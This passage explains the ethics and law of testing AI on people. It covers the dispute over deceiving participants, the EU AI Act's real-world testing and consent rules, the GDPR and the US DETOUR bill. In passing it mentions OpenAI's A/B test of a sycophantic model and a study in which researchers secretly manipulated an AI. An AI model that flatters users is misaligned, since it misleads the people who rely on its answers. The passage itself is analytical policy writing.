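Debriefing can also be unpleasant. An expert may be embarrassed to learn that a coin toss decided much of their analysis, and an older person may lose confidence after falling for a fake discount, but several of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers said they appreciated the lesson. Researchers can make embarrassment less likely by telling people how common the mistake was.

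### The economists' ban on deception

Experimental economists avoid most of these problems by refusing to lie to participants. No law requires this, but researchers who break the rule can expect trouble getting published, according to *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026). The rule bans only false statements, so researchers may still withhold their hypothesis. Psychologists accept false statements if a study needs them, an ethics board approves, and researchers debrief the participants.

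The economists' main concern is trust. People who suspect a trick behave differently, which spoils the results, and people who learn in a debriefing that one researcher lied may doubt the next, honest one. Many AI studies recruit from the same few websites, where some people take part in many studies. A psychologist could reply that the harm may be small, since none of the 50 analysts in the Anthropic study guessed how the researchers had manipulated the AI. But those analysts were professionals doing a realistic job, and regular survey-takers may be warier.

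The dispute matters for AI research because some studies use fake AI. Collins describes a study in which people received suggestions for replacing ingredients in a meal. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made them correct 75% of the time to control the errors. In another study, researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, then showed them predictions that were right only 58% of the time in part of the main task. They wanted to study excessive reliance on AI, but Collins points out that they had given participants a good reason to rely on the model.

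The two rules would treat common designs quite differently:

| Design | Economists' ban | Psychologists' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A real AI with secret instructions to argue honestly for one side | Probably acceptable, if researchers state nothing false about it | Acceptable with review and debriefing |
| Scripted replies presented as AI | Forbidden; researchers must use a real model or disclose the script | Acceptable if the study needs them |
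| A false accuracy figure for the AI | Forbidden | Acceptable if the study needs it, but participants' trust is then partly justified |
| Imitation scam emails | Forbidden without warning; easier to defend if volunteers agree to receive them | Acceptable with review, low risk and debriefing |

A ban can also encourage evasive wording. Collins describes researchers who avoided an outright lie by attributing an average of other people's guesses to an "algorithm". That was technically true, but participants probably imagined something more sophisticated.

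The economists have the better case on scripted replies. Researchers once had to fake an AI because building one was too difficult, but they can now instruct a real model to make certain kinds of mistakes. They lose some control, since a model won't err the same way every time, but they learn how people respond to a real system. They could also generate the replies in advance with a real model, choose the ones they need and tell participants about the selection.

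A complete ban on deception would go too far for research on fraud, because deception is what researchers need to measure. Researchers could address much of the economists' concern by asking volunteers to agree in advance to receive imitation scams. The volunteers would have reason to be suspicious of the study's emails, but they would not discover afterwards that the researchers had broken their word.

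## Laws and bills on consent to AI testing

Researchers who test AI on volunteers usually ask for consent because a university, funder or journal expects it. In August 2026 the European Union began requiring consent by law for some companies' tests. The United States has no comparable law. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of one, the DETOUR Act, since 2019, but none has passed.

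### Which tests the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates finished products. It exempts developers' research and testing before launch, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Real-world testing means a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

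The rules on such tests apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and policing. They also include some AI that keeps a product safe, if the product falls under one of the safety laws in Annex I, which cover medical devices, toys and vehicles, among other things.

If a company follows the testing rules, the test doesn't count as putting the system on the market. Otherwise, once the Act's product requirements apply, the company would have to meet all of them before testing the system on anyone.

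### Approval, time limits and oversight

Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires a company to write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and to send it to the national market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence. A test could therefore begin without anyone at the authority having read the plan. The Act preserves any ethics review that other laws require but does not add one.

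The company must also register the test in an EU database. Under Article 71, only regulators can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public, so registration gives outsiders little information about what companies are testing.

A test can last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and anyone vulnerable because of age or disability must receive appropriate protection. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

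Under the EU AI Act, a company testing an AI system must report it if someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health, or if the system breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. The company must then reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. Authorities can inspect a test without warning, and Article 76 lets them suspend or end it. The company is liable for any damage under existing law, but the Act creates no compensation fund, so an injured person may still have to sue.

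### What people must know before they agree

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, participants must freely consent before the test begins. The company must first give them "concise, clear, relevant, and understandable" information about:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part
- their right to refuse, or to leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it
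- how to ask for the AI's output to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's registration number and whom to contact.

The company must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. People who withdraw can demand that the company immediately and permanently delete their personal data, but withdrawing doesn't undo what has already happened.

This is far more than Facebook's users got from a general data policy. Oddly, the list mentions inconvenience but not risk, even though the Act classifies these systems as high-risk. The Act's definition of informed consent largely makes up for this omission, because it requires companies to tell people everything relevant to their decision.

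Article 61 also has no equivalent of the American waiver that lets a review board approve deception. A company could still randomly assign people to one of two versions without telling them which one they had, but it couldn't give them a false purpose for the test. Some useful tests that seem to require deception could be run without it. For example, to check whether recruiters notice when hiring software makes a mistake, the company could tell them that it will plant errors without saying when, much as researchers can warn volunteers to expect imitation scams.

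### Police tests without consent

Article 60 exempts law enforcement from getting consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, part of the Act's official explanation, mentions no other exception.

Suppose police want to test software that searches recorded street footage for suspects' faces. They can't ask everyone in the footage for consent, and the suspects would probably refuse. The police may run the test without consent, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people in the footage, and the police must delete those people's personal data afterwards. Read strictly, this would stop officers from questioning someone because the software had matched their face during the test.

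The people this strict condition protects can't check whether the police have followed it. They don't know about the test, so they can't complain or withdraw, and Articles 60 and 61 don't require anyone to tell them later. The police also register the test in a secure, non-public part of the database. After a test, the police could often publish where and when it took place without spoiling the results.

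### Cars and Article 60a

Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended it to products such as medical devices. It also added Article 60a for products that the AI Act leaves mainly to other safety laws, including cars, trains, aircraft and machinery. The European Commission had argued that wider use of real-world testing would benefit the car industry.

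The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* allows tests only in countries that have adopted a framework for them and notified the Commission. The company must then agree a testing plan with the relevant authority, whose silence doesn't count as approval. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent, the right to withdraw, oversight, incident reporting and liability. It can leave out EU registration and the requirement that the AI's decisions be reversible, which would be impractical for systems such as emergency braking.

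The consent rule doesn't protect bystanders, because the Act defines a subject as someone who participates in a test. That would include a passenger and perhaps a safety operator, but probably not a pedestrian crossing the road.

Bystanders get some protection from the other rules. The framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and this isn't limited to participants. Companies must also report deaths and serious injuries, whoever suffers them. If Arizona had required an agreed plan in 2018, officials could at least have asked Uber why one person was supervising each car. But each country decides how demanding its framework is and could agree to a weak plan.

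### When the rules apply

The testing rules took effect well before the requirements for finished products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the date for the new testing provisions, and the amendment itself gives the later ones:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Articles 60 and 61 on testing and consent | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 60a on cars and similar products | 2 August 2026, in countries that adopt a framework |
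| Product requirements for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Product requirements for high-risk AI under product-safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a company can launch a hiring system without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, and afterwards most of them will apply to that system only if the company significantly changes its design. For 16 months, a company that tests its system first may face more rules than one that launches without testing, which creates a perverse incentive to skip the test. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 either, so it is unclear how strictly authorities can enforce Article 60's testing rules before then.

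### Testing a hiring system on real applicants

Suppose a German firm has built software that ranks job applicants, and wants to test it on 2,000 people applying to a supermarket chain. If it followed Articles 60 and 61 in full, it would take these steps:

1. The firm writes a plan to compare the software's shortlists with the recruiters' over four months, and to check whether the software treats disabled applicants fairly.
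2. It gives the supermarket instructions and everything relevant to its decision to take part. They sign an agreement setting out their responsibilities.
3. It sends the plan to the German authority and waits for approval, or for 30 days if German law accepts silence.
4. It registers the test. The EU AI Act's *Annex IX* asks for contact details, a short description of the system and a summary of the plan.
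5. The supermarket asks each applicant for consent before the software sees their application, and gives them a dated copy.
6. Trained recruiters oversee the test and can overrule any ranking. If an applicant withdraws, the firm stops ranking them and deletes their data on request.
7. If the software unlawfully discriminates against disabled applicants, the firm reports a serious incident and fixes the problem or stops the test.
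8. When the test ends, the firm tells the authority what it found.

Ensuring that consent is freely given is probably the hardest part. Someone who needs the job may worry that refusing will count against them, even if the form says it won't. An outside organisation could collect the consent forms so that recruiters never learn who refused. Recruiters would also have to judge those who refused just as carefully as everyone else.

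A rejection is also hard to reverse once someone else has the job. The safest approach is for recruiters to choose without seeing the rankings, and for the firm to compare their choices with the rankings afterwards. That wouldn't show how the software changes recruiters' decisions. To study that, the firm could have a second recruiter review each rejection before the supermarket fills the job.

Even then, the test might miss discrimination. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants are disabled, and the software would shortlist 15% of disabled applicants but 20% of the others over the long run. The firm would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, and less if many people refused to take part. The firm would need to include more employers, run the test for longer, or both.

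### Chatbots, feeds and European data protection

Most of the A/B tests that have caused controversy would fall outside Article 60. A general chatbot or recommendation feed is not normally a high-risk system, and Article 60 covers only tests before launch. OpenAI would not have needed a plan or consent to test its sycophantic update, and neither would TikTok for its holdout group. A chatbot designed to interview job applicants would be high-risk, but once it was on the market, the company could try a new version on half the applicants without Article 61 consent. A substantial change might require a fresh assessment.

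The Act's ban on manipulation is broader because it applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Facebook's experiment with slightly more negative feeds would almost certainly not meet all those conditions. The Act also exempts AI that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a European university that repeated the Reddit experiment might argue that the ban did not apply.

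The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more tests, because it applies whenever a company uses personal data. The company must have a legal basis for using the data, explain why it is using it, and collect no more than it needs. If the risk to people is likely to be high, the company must assess that risk beforehand. Using data about someone's health, politics or sex life generally requires explicit consent or another narrow justification. This requirement could apply to a test that looks for signs of depression.

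Consent is only one of several legal bases for using ordinary data. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if people's rights don't outweigh them. It then doesn't have to ask users first, but they can object. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could justify the extensive data collection at issue, especially if the user was a child. A platform that experiments on teenagers should therefore be wary of relying on this basis.

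The GDPR mainly governs what companies do with data, so a company could handle everyone's data lawfully during a test and still upset them. Consent under the AI Act is separate from consent to data use. The hiring firm would need both applicants' agreement to the test and a legal basis for using their data.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative interfaces and addictive design. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas but question its scope and coherence. If the Act becomes law, companies could no longer test banned designs on users, but this protection is different from asking users for their consent to an experiment.

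### Review boards for consumer experiments

American reformers have focused on the behavioural experiments that the EU's testing rules don't cover. In 2013, the year before Facebook published its emotional contagion study, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards", small interdisciplinary committees within companies that would check studies of consumers against principles set in advance.

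Like Facebook's later review group, such a board would depend on the company whose experiments it reviewed. In 2015 the Obama administration included a related idea in a draft privacy bill, which would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approve privacy review boards. Congress never passed the bill.

### The DETOUR bill

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act would go further by making consent and review compulsory, but only for online services with more than 100 million users. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, first introduced it in 2019, according to Dark Reading's *Senate bill would ban social networks social engineering tricks*.

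The bill would stop these companies from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent. Accepting the general terms of service would not be enough, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced DETOUR (Deceptive Experiences to Online Users Reduction) Act*. The definition of consent in AGORA's archived copy, *DETOUR Act*, requires users to learn about a specific practice and then authorise it through a clear and freely given act.

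Companies would also have to disclose their experiments (at least every 90 days under the 2019 text) and set up independent review boards to oversee them. Other provisions would ban interfaces that undermine users' choices or encourage compulsive use by children. The 2021 version provided for a professional standards body to develop guidance, according to BillTrack50.

No version of the bill has got out of committee. Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced one in the House of Representatives in December 2020, and senators reintroduced the bill in December 2021 and July 2023. The 2023 version died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Nobody appears to have introduced a new version by late 2026, although John Thune, a sponsor in 2021, has since become Senate majority leader.

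This table shows how the European testing rules and the DETOUR bill would probably apply to the same tests, if both had been in force where each took place:

| Test | EU testing rules | DETOUR bill |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's emotional contagion study | No | Yes |
| TikTok's holdout group | No | Probably |
| OpenAI's A/B test of a sycophantic model | No | Probably |
| Koko's AI-written support messages | No | No, too few users |
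| The Reddit persuasion experiment | No | No, Reddit did not run it |
| A hiring system before launch | Yes | Not usually |
| A self-driving car on public roads | Yes, under a national framework | No |

The bill's size limit spares small companies the cost of a review board, but the number of users is a poor measure of how vulnerable they are. Koko would be exempt even though many of its users were distressed teenagers.

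### What American consumer law already reaches

The FTC can already act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. OkCupid's false compatibility scores seem to fit. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Withholding a safety feature could qualify, but the FTC would have to show that the injury was substantial. State attorneys general have similar powers, which New York is using against TikTok.

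These laws mainly punish misconduct after it happens. They don't require anyone to approve a test beforehand, and a secret experiment that doesn't mislead anyone about anything important may be legal. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation.

Maryland has a stricter law, which since 2002 has applied the Common Rule to all research on human subjects in the state, whoever pays for it. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry complained to the state that Facebook and OkCupid had broken this law, but Maryland does not appear to have taken either company to court. A company could argue that a private product test isn't "research" as the Common Rule defines it.

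### Would consent rules do more harm than good?

Critics of DETOUR say it is too vague. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* argues that the bill would let the FTC second-guess every design decision and, on the broadest reading, could make nearly all large websites presumptively illegal. AdExchanger's *A new bill could make it illegal for online platforms to exploit* notes that the consent rule could affect ordinary user-experience tests.

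Lawmakers could fix this by exempting changes to layout or wording that pose no more than minimal risk and don't mislead anyone. Facebook's internal reviewers already sorted tests by risk, so sorting them this way is practical. Review could still delay a safety fix, but a law could let companies give everyone the fix immediately and require approval only for withholding it from some people. Under such a law, TikTok would have needed approval only to withhold its safeguard from the holdout group.

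Many people already click through cookie notices without reading them, and a user who joined dozens of tests a month would soon do the same with consent forms, a problem known as consent fatigue. A single consent setting for all low-risk tests would be easier to use, but it might not meet DETOUR's requirement for consent to a specific practice. It would be better to relax that requirement for low-risk tests and save separate requests for experiments that could seriously affect people, so that users have some reason to read each request.

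Companies might also fear that too few people would agree, but most large platforms could find enough volunteers. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 320,000 people split into two equal groups, by the formula used earlier for TikTok's holdout group. A platform with 100 million users would need only 0.32% of them to volunteer, although volunteers aren't typical users.

The most serious objection is that companies might stop measuring the effects of their changes. DETOUR's rule on experiments would require consent to try a new feed on 1% of users but not to impose the same feed on everyone, so a company might well skip the test. This would write into law the inconsistency that Michelle Meyer calls the A/B illusion.

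This is a good reason to regulate risky changes as well as experiments. From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies to show that their hiring systems meet its requirements, even if they skip the test. Testing will help them gather that evidence, so they will have much less to gain from launching without a test. A revised DETOUR bill could similarly require review of any change likely to cause serious harm, whether the company planned to give it to 1% of users or all of them.
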